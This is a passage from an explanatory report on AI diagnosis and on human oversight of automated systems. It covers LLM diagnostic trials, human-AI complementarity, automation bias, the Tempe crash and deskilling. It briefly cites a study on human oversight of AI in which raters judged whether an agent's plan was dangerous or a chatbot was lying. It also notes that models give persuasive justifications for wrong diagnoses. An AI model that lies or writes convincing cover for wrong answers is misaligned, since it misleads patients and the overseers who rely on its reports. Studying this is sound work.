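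Evidence from real patients is scarcer. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced doctors on 76 randomly selected patients from an emergency department in Boston. The model and the doctors proposed diagnoses from the text available at three stages of each patient's visit. Two other doctors scored the proposals and could almost never tell which came from the AI. The table shows the share of patients for whom the model and each doctor found the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

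| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admitted to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better of the two doctors. By the time of admission, when much more information was available, its lead had shrunk to two patients. None of these diagnoses affected anyone's treatment.

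AMIE has also interviewed real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 people chat with it up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. Of the 98 who attended, AMIE had put the final diagnosis first on its list for 56%, in the top three for about 75% and anywhere on the list for 90%. Evaluators who did not know which work was AMIE's found no significant difference between its lists and the doctors', or in how safe and appropriate the treatment plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

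AMIE's clear lead over doctors in the simulations thus disappeared with real patients. But these doctors could examine the patients, and they received AMIE's chat and list of diagnoses beforehand, although some did not read them. AMIE may therefore also have influenced some of the final diagnoses that the researchers later used to score it, since for 52 of the 98 patients the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgment with no test to confirm it. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these 52 patients, although their conditions may have been easier to diagnose.

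A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one, but once corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and its 100 patients are too few to reveal rare but dangerous mistakes.

### Weaker results

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They took 21 language models through 29 teaching cases step by step. The models usually got the final diagnosis right, but often failed more than 80% of the questions that asked for a differential diagnosis. The researchers concluded that language models settle on a single answer too early and are not safe to use with patients without supervision.

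The 80% figure depends heavily on the scoring. A model failed a question unless it selected every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model classifies each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently, it gets all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸) and fails the question the other 83%. On a more lenient measure, the models' overall accuracy was 81% to 90%.

Rao and colleagues also left the optional reasoning modes switched off, and no doctors took the test, so their results don't contradict the studies in which AI beat doctors. But they support the finding that models perform worse early in a case. When Buckley and colleagues gave o3 only the first event in each patient's history, its top ten diagnoses included the correct one 27% of the time. Doctors also do worse with less information, so o1 could have its largest lead over them at triage even though its own accuracy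 was lowest there.

AI does less well when compared with a specialist. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* gave several models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an exam in prenatal diagnosis. Both got full marks on matching related facts, and overall the models did as well as a mid-career doctor or better. But on questions about individual cases, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points behind the chief physician. A hospital with such a specialist would gain less from the AI than a clinic without one.

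### How machines go wrong

Some of the mistakes in these studies resemble human ones, but machine learning systems also fail in ways that doctors seldom do. One such failure is shortcut learning, which means relying on the wrong clue, as the skin-lesion program did with doctors' ink markings.

A model can also learn to use a hospital's mark on an X-ray as a shortcut. Suppose the training set has 1,000 images from an intensive care unit, where 500 patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from an outpatient clinic, where 20 do. A program that flags every image with the intensive care unit's mark finds 500 of the 520 pneumonia cases, a sensitivity of 96%. It also clears 980 of the 1,480 patients without pneumonia, a specificity of 66%, without using any information about the lungs. It would be useless inside the intensive care unit because it would flag everyone. A real model would probably combine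 the mark with genuine signs of disease, so its test score would be too high but still plausible.

Averages can also hide poor results for some patients. If a system correctly diagnoses only 50% of a group that makes up 5% of patients, but 90% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 88%. In Tu and colleagues' study, AMIE matched or beat the doctors in every specialty except the combined category of obstetrics, gynecology and urology. In a separate test with simulated patients, its diagnoses were less accurate for those with low English literacy. Such patients may also be among those with the least access to a doctor, and so the most likely to depend on a chatbot.

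Accuracy can fall when a system moves to a new hospital, as when Google's screening system at first flagged too many women in London. A language model that reads only text doesn't depend on scanner settings, but its accuracy could still change because hospitals differ in how staff write notes and which tests they order early.

Much of the evidence for language models comes from very few hospitals. The *New England Journal* cases are from Massachusetts General, and the studies of emergency and clinic patients both took place at Beth Israel Deaconess, also in Boston. In a study by Tu and colleagues, actors in Canada and India performed the same 40 scenarios, and AMIE did equally well in both countries. This offers some reassurance, but a shared script removes many of the differences between real patients in the two places.

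Language models can also give a wrong answer with great confidence. Nori and colleagues describe a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. Used alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrator, using the same model, asked whether he had swallowed hand sanitizer before it ordered any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Better instructions can therefore prevent some such errors.

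A doctor might have made o3's mistake, since it looks a lot like premature closure. However, a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small test of older models on ten cases, found that several gave persuasive explanations for incorrect diagnoses. A patient, or a doctor in a hurry, could not tell from the quality of the explanation whether the answer was right.

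### What accuracy scores leave out

Most of these tests give the AI information that people have already collected. Staff had questioned and examined the emergency patients and decided what to write in their notes. Brodeur and colleagues point out that doctors also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. Models have been weaker with images than with text. When o3 was given only the images and tables from the journal's cases, it put the correct diagnosis first in 19% of them. AMIE's interviews are a better test of gathering information, but AMIE still cannot physically examine a patient.

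An accuracy score also gives every error equal weight. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 15 of 100 patients, one of them dangerously, while a program misdiagnoses ten, three of them dangerously. The program is more accurate but does more harm. Brodeur and colleagues measured how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those too dangerous to overlook, appeared on the lists of possible diagnoses for 18 teaching cases. An early version of o1 typically included 92% of them, which was not significantly better than doctors, so its higher general accuracy doesn't show that it misses fewer emergencies.

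There is also little evidence about false alarms. None of the patients in Nori and colleagues' cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure how often the orchestrator would diagnose a disease in someone without one. A program that suspected a rare disease in every patient might do well on these cases but would be harmful in a family doctor's clinic. Tu and colleagues included ten scenarios designed mainly around patients with no worrying new condition. AMIE also seemed to do better than the doctors on these, but ten are too few to be sure.

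A correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to better care. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* quotes Peter Brodeur's warning that a model could name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that might harm the patient. None of these studies measured whether patients recovered sooner or lived longer because of the AI's diagnosis. In the clinic study, the researchers did not show AMIE's treatment plans to patients or their doctors. The large breast screening trial in Sweden did track women's later health, but it tested doctors working with AI rather than AI alone.

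## Is a person working with a machine more accurate than either alone?

Doctors and diagnostic programs make different mistakes, so a hospital might hope that they would make fewer together. Researchers call it complementarity when the pair is more accurate than the better of the two alone. If a doctor improves with the program's help but is still less accurate than the program alone, involving the doctor has made the final decisions less accurate.

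### When a reviewer reduces errors

Suppose a machine gives an answer in every case, and a person reviews each answer and can change it. Let m be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Errors that get past the reviewer make up m(1 − c) of all cases, and errors that the reviewer introduces make up (1 − m)w. The combined error rate is therefore

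m(1 − c) + (1 − m)w

This is lower than m only if

mc > (1 − m)w

In other words, the reviewer has to correct more errors than they introduce.

Human review can make an accurate machine's results worse. Suppose a machine errs on 1% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of those errors but wrongly overrides 1% of the correct answers. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 40 of them but introduces 99 new ones among the 9,900 correct answers, which leaves 159 errors, a rate of about 1.6%. To avoid increasing the number of errors, the reviewer could wrongly override at most 40 correct answers, or about one in 250.

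The same reviewer would be useful with a less accurate machine. If the machine erred on 10% of 10,000 cases, the reviewer would correct 400 errors and make 90 correct answers wrong, which would cut the error rate to 6.9%. For this reviewer, the break-even point is a machine error rate of about 2.4%. A hospital could therefore buy better software, keep the same reviewer, and not notice that the reviews had started adding more errors than they removed.

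The rule treats all errors as equally bad. In the first example, the review would still reduce total harm if the average error it corrected were more than about 2.5 times as harmful as the average error it introduced. This could easily happen in cancer screening, if the reviewer mostly catches missed cancers and the errors they introduce are mostly unnecessary recalls. In driving, a needless stop usually delays the car by a few seconds, but on a fast road it can cause a rear-end crash.

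### Opportunity and risk

A reviewer can correct the machine only where they know better. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people know better by having people and AI models answer the same 3,957 questions separately. They call the share of questions that only the people got right the opportunity, and the share that only the model got right the risk.

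For Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the results were:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The people were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong in 12.7% of cases, so someone who always picked the right answer when either source had it would score 78.0%.

Opportunity minus risk always equals the person's accuracy minus the machine's, which here is −2.8 points. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine will therefore make the results worse if they always impose their own answer. To help, they have to override the machine selectively and correct more errors than they introduce.

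Choosing between two equally accurate sources cannot improve accuracy if they fail on the same cases. People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions. If their errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 13% (0.375 × 0.347), so some questions were presumably hard for everyone. Still, people complemented a model better than another model did. On the questions that Shi and colleagues kept for testing, a perfect chooser between people and either Sonnet or Google's Gemini would have scored at least 78.1%, compared with 74.9% for a perfect chooser between the two models.

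The questions concerned the oversight of AI, not medicine or driving. People judged whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a chatbot was lying, and some questions tested factual knowledge. Each human answer was the most common one among three paid online workers. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that AI found difficult and rejected those on which a test model scored 70% or more. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement, because the opportunity can never exceed the machine's error rate. If a machine errs on 1% of cases, even a perfect chooser could gain at most one percentage point.

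Shi and colleagues then tried to gain some of the 12.7 points. They tested rules that choose between the human's answer and the model's, mostly by how confident each was, in 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than using only the human or only the model, whichever was more accurate.

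The study also tested giving the raters AI assistance before they answered. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
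| People's accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People became more accurate on the questions that the models got right, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. A reviewer who is right only when the machine is right does not improve on the machine's accuracy. The raters' ability to recognize dangerous plans fell from 89.7% without assistance to 81.2% and 84.9% with it. Offering alternatives did not help much. On the questions about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

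Shi and colleagues did not assign raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. But the drop was similar for both methods, so these differences are less likely to explain all of it.

### Two reviews of the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare very different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a small correction for sample size. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

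People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

One research team in the review used the same design for several tasks, with an AI of the same accuracy each time:

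| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

By the break-even rule, the people looking at birds must have corrected more of the AI's wrong answers than they spoiled right ones, by a margin of 17% of all cases. The people judging hotel reviews spoiled more than they corrected, by 4% of all cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The people judging hotel reviews also faced a harder problem, because their risk exceeded their opportunity by 18 points.

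The losses came mainly from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), although chance could explain this gain. Deciding whether to recall a woman after a mammogram is a decision task. In over 95% of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a doctor would.

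Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

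The figure of −0.35 is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the rest did not measure the AI alone. Those experiments may also be unusual. For instance, researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone on tasks it can plausibly do without help, where a person has least to add. The Swedish breast screening trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show complementarity.

AI assistance improved people's performance more when the AI was stronger than the person. This fits the earlier finding, since a person can improve a lot with a strong AI's help and still score lower than the AI alone. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, and combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review found no significant effect of explanations or of dividing the work, but only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance.

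*AutoAnalysis* treats these patterns as exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from others in many ways. Results vary enormously between experiments and mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so the average effect size (g) is a poor guide to the effect in any particular hospital. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate collections of studies, one assembled by hand, led to the same conclusion.

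### Doctors with a language model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an early and much-cited trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored their reasoning, including the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis, their final diagnosis and the next steps they proposed.

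Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case independently, then compare its views with the doctor's and criticize both. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The rest answered first and could then revise.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial in which Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model approved for medical use in Europe. 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, tried to diagnose three patients with rare rheumatic conditions. Half of the doctors had the tool's help.

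| Trial | What it scored | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Reasoning (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Reasoning (average) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | Reasoning (average) | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Rheumatology trial | Correct leading diagnosis | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

None of the trials showed that a person working with a machine was more accurate than either alone. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the AI's help made no significant difference to doctors' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors who used it. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4, whereas the doctors may have written poor ones or dismissed correct suggestions. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial did not test either explanation. Goh and colleagues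 warned against using their result to justify diagnosis by AI without a doctor, because doctors had already selected and summarized the information in the cases.

When doctors in Everett and colleagues' study answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They still scored slightly lower than the AI alone, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

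Both trials used the same cases and versions of the same model, and the doctors scored about the same without help. The better result in the later trial may therefore come from the way Everett and colleagues structured the work. But the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that its doctors also had more experience with such tools. The two explanations are hard to separate because doctors were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

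The order of work also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had seen them first, but in only 3% when it had not. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may be seeing their own opinion repeated. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the program analyze the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and probably have the doctor answer before seeing the program's.

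In the rheumatology trial, the AI was no more accurate than the doctors, so they could not gain much just by following it. They might still have gained by recognizing which of its answers were wrong, but their accuracy with the tool was the same as the tool's own. Knitza and colleagues suspected that the doctors relied on it too heavily. After using it, these doctors' accuracy rose from 22% to 33% of cases, but their average confidence rose more, from 39% to 57%.

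The tool did save time. Doctors who used it took an average of 94 seconds per case, and the others took 206 seconds to reach about the same accuracy. The study used only three cases, though, so another choice of diseases could have given a very different result.

### Radiologists who discount good advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by trusting a machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray. The AI's estimates were based only on the X-ray. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

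The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, but seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's, which helped when the AI was confident but made their estimates worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both estimates came partly from the same image.

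As an example of this second mistake, suppose half the patients in a group have pneumonia, and the radiologist and the AI each put the probability for one of them at 70%. If they had used unrelated evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 would multiply to 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. But if both relied on the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI's estimate adds nothing, and a radiologist who moves to 84% instead of staying at 70% has counted the shadow twice.

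Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make its advice harmful, though the radiologist gains less than they could. Double counting can make the advice harmful, because it leads people to change estimates that were already about right. The researchers calculated that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it would be best to have either a radiologist or the AI decide most cases alone, and to show radiologists the AI's advice in only a few. This requires a good way of deciding who gets which case, which is a form of deferral.

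A second experiment supports part of this account. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people give AI advice too little weight.

The benefit of AI also varied between radiologists. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed data from the same 227 people, counting each estimate above 50% as a positive diagnosis. Their accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate to begin with tended to gain more, as did those whose confidence closely matched their accuracy. Both patterns fit the break-even rule, since a less accurate radiologist has more mistakes for the AI to correct, and one who knows how often they are wrong should be better at judging when to defer to it. But these are correlations, and Martin did not test whether training people to judge their own accuracy would increase the benefit.

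Radiologists may also come to trust a tool as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans in a hospital system that introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. At first they rejected 30% of the embolisms the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned how reliable the tool was, or they may have started to accept its errors too, which would be automation bias. Patients' death rate did not change, but it is too crude a measure of diagnostic accuracy to show which explanation is right.

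### Other reasons for the mixed results

The kind of decision may also matter. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* compares Goh and colleagues' trial with another in which 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in written cases. With GPT-4, they scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Treatment decisions may leave more room for useful suggestions, because several steps can be appropriate and a doctor can easily forget one. The extra time may also have helped.

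In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations when an AI helped them during the consultation, and in 65% without it. Help at that stage can prompt the doctor to ask another question, which is impossible once somebody has written up the case.

The person can also advise the machine. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports on a study by Lam and colleagues (2025) in which language models ranked diagnoses better after receiving pooled input from several doctors. Everett and colleagues' AI also changed its list after seeing a doctor's answer, but one doctor's answer is less reliable than the pooled opinions of several. A model that tends to adopt people's advice will do better or worse depending on how good the advice is.

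A person is most likely to add to the machine's accuracy when they have information it lacks, as the radiologists did when they saw the clinical history. This advantage will shrink as hospitals give their programs access to more of the patient's record, although a doctor can still examine the patient and ask questions.

None of these trials involved driving. A driver may also know something that the car does not, such as that a child has just run behind a parked van, but may have about a second to decide whether the car is wrong. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study spent more than ten minutes on each case.

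## Can a person watch a machine and catch its errors?

A driver who has about a second to overrule a car must already be looking at the road. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight fails easily because people may miss a wrong output or fail to intervene effectively. Yet In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that people tend to trust an AI system more when a human oversees it, even if the overseer doesn't make it more accurate.

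To catch an error, overseers have to pay attention, be willing to doubt the machine, and know the task well enough to recognize a mistake. Working with a reliable machine for a long time can weaken all three.

### Watching for rare failures

Engineers often automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Having operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that automatic alarms should monitor for rare faults, although somebody still has to notice if an alarm stops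 working.

A more reliable machine gives people less reason to watch it. If a car makes e dangerous errors per mile and its driver misses a share q of them, then

uncaught errors per mile = e × q

Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 2% of them. That leaves 20 uncaught errors per million miles. A better version makes one error every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and now misses 20%, which still leaves 20 uncaught errors per million miles. Someone who drives 30 miles a day would see an error about once a month in the older car and about once a year in the newer one, so they might understandably relax.

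Drivers also need time to take control, because they have to look up, find the hazard, work out what the car is doing and choose a response. At 70 mph, a car travels about 500 feet in the five seconds this might take. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has much less information, and usually faces an abnormal situation that demands more skill than normal operation.

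Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

### The crash in Tempe

Uber's test car in Tempe relied on a person to intervene in emergencies like the one in which it killed a pedestrian in 2018. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds before the crash.

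| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected the pedestrian. |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determined that a crash was imminent and beyond the limits of its braking. Its design left the response to the operator. |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up. |
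| 0.02 seconds | She began to steer left. |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. By a rough calculation, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, can stop a car traveling at 45 mph in about 4.4 seconds. Someone who saw the pedestrian when the sensors did could have stopped in time. A person might have noticed her later than the sensors did at night, but even late braking would have reduced the impact speed. With one second left, the operator had less time than most people need to react.

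The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine because it usually works. She was on her second lap of an established test route, so she may have expected nothing unusual. The half-hour limit does not explain her inattention, because the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes and she had been glancing away throughout the trip.

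Uber had also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera inside the car recorded the operator, but the company rarely reviewed such recordings. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

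After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB said these changes in procedure began to address the problem, but that doesn't show how many crashes they would prevent. The case shows that a camera is little use if nobody acts on what it records. Even a camera that sounds an immediate warning can detect only where a driver's eyes are pointing, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

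Uber also re-enabled the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking for use while Uber's software was driving. The braking was probably the more dependable remedy, because it works even if the operator is not paying attention.

### Supervised cars on ordinary roads

The Tempe operator worked for a company that was responsible for supervising her. Drivers who buy a car with partial automation, such as General Motors' Super Cruise or Ford's BlueCruise, have the same task, but usually with less training and no supervisor. The IIHS warning about monotony and misplaced trust concerned these drivers.

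Researchers cannot easily judge from crash records how well these drivers keep watch, because when a driver catches a mistake in time, there is usually no crash and so no report. To calculate the share of errors that drivers catch, researchers would need to know how often the car would have crashed if the driver had not stepped in, and NHTSA's reports do not include that figure.

Tesla sells a driving system that a person must supervise, and it has run robotaxis with a safety monitor on board. It redacts the descriptions of what happened from its crash reports, so outsiders cannot tell how often a person on board prevented a crash or failed to.

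If a company wants to remove the monitors from its fleet, a good safety record with them is weak evidence about driverless operation, unless the company also publishes how often they intervened and what would probably have happened otherwise. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles caused by software errors, and its monitors catch 90% of the errors that would otherwise end in a crash. Without the monitors, it would have ten such crashes per million miles.

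### Accepting wrong advice

People can be alert and still accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied this in mammogram readers with three levels of experience. An AI system suggested a score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Decision Support Systems for Mammography* reported that wrong suggestions could impair readers at every level. But Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not test the readers without AI, so it cannot show whether they would have done better with no advice.

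In a later mammography experiment, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so the AI's advice seems to have affected where they looked as well as how they judged what they saw.

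A program with this effect can still be worth using. Let s be the share of cancers that the AI finds. Suppose readers' sensitivity rises by g on the cancers it finds and falls by d on those it misses. Overall sensitivity improves if

s × g > (1 − s) × d

If d is 32 percentage points, as in the experiment, and the AI finds 80% of cancers, readers need to gain more than 8 points on the cancers it finds. If it finds 95%, a gain of less than 2 points is enough. In the Swedish screening trial, sensitivity was higher with AI support, so any losses of this kind must have been smaller than the gains. But the women whose cancers the AI misses may be worse off than without it.

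Doctors using language models can make the same mistake, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

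| | Sound advice | Flawed advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three cases, the reasoning score on those must have fallen by about 28 points, twice the average drop.

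The course did not make doctors immune to wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so the doctors who received flawed advice might have scored no better on their own. Advice that is wrong half the time is also unusual. A more reliable program would mislead doctors less often, but they would have less reason to suspect its errors.

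### Answering first, explanations and planted errors

One proposed remedy is for doctors to commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. This makes them examine the case independently and leaves a record of any disagreement. The evidence that this improves accuracy is weak. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's analysis first. However, the researchers did not insert errors into the AI's advice, so the trial was a poor test of whether answering first protects doctors from being misled.

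Thomas Dratsch suggested several ways to reduce automation bias, according to RSNA, the North American radiologists' society. Programs could show the probability of each output, hospitals could teach staff how the system reaches its conclusions, and doctors could be made to feel accountable for their own decisions. These suggestions were not findings of the mammogram study.

Seeing an AI's probabilities did not make radiologists more accurate on average in a study by Agarwal and colleagues, and two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues differ on whether explanations help.

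Another option is to plant errors. A hospital could put a few deliberately wrong AI outputs into a radiologist's workload and correct them before they affect a patient. If a radiologist reviews 100 scans a day and the AI errs on one in 1,000, the radiologist sees a real error about every ten days. With two planted errors a day, the radiologist has much more reason to keep looking.

Planted errors would also measure how well the review works. Over 20 working days, the hospital would plant 40 errors. If the radiologist caught 28, the detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. Only about two real errors would occur in the same period, and the hospital might never learn of those the radiologist missed. The estimate is only useful if the planted errors resemble real ones, which are likely to be subtler than anything a colleague invents.

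Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to increase a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, since the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work. Her warning about trust is not based on a measurement of how planted errors affect operators. A hospital could test it by planting errors and recording whether reviewers start to override more of the AI's correct outputs. A similar test with drivers would need a simulator, because planting a steering error on a public road would be unsafe.

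It may also help to check fewer cases more carefully. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. These were participants' impressions from four workshops, so they don't show that selective checking catches more errors.

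### Losing the skill to check

Even an attentive and skeptical overseer needs to know what a correct answer looks like. Bainbridge pointed out that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be an expert at the task. She also worried that early automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

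Much of the recent medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI programs mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI. The centers then used AI on some days and not on others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

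Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 22.4%, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

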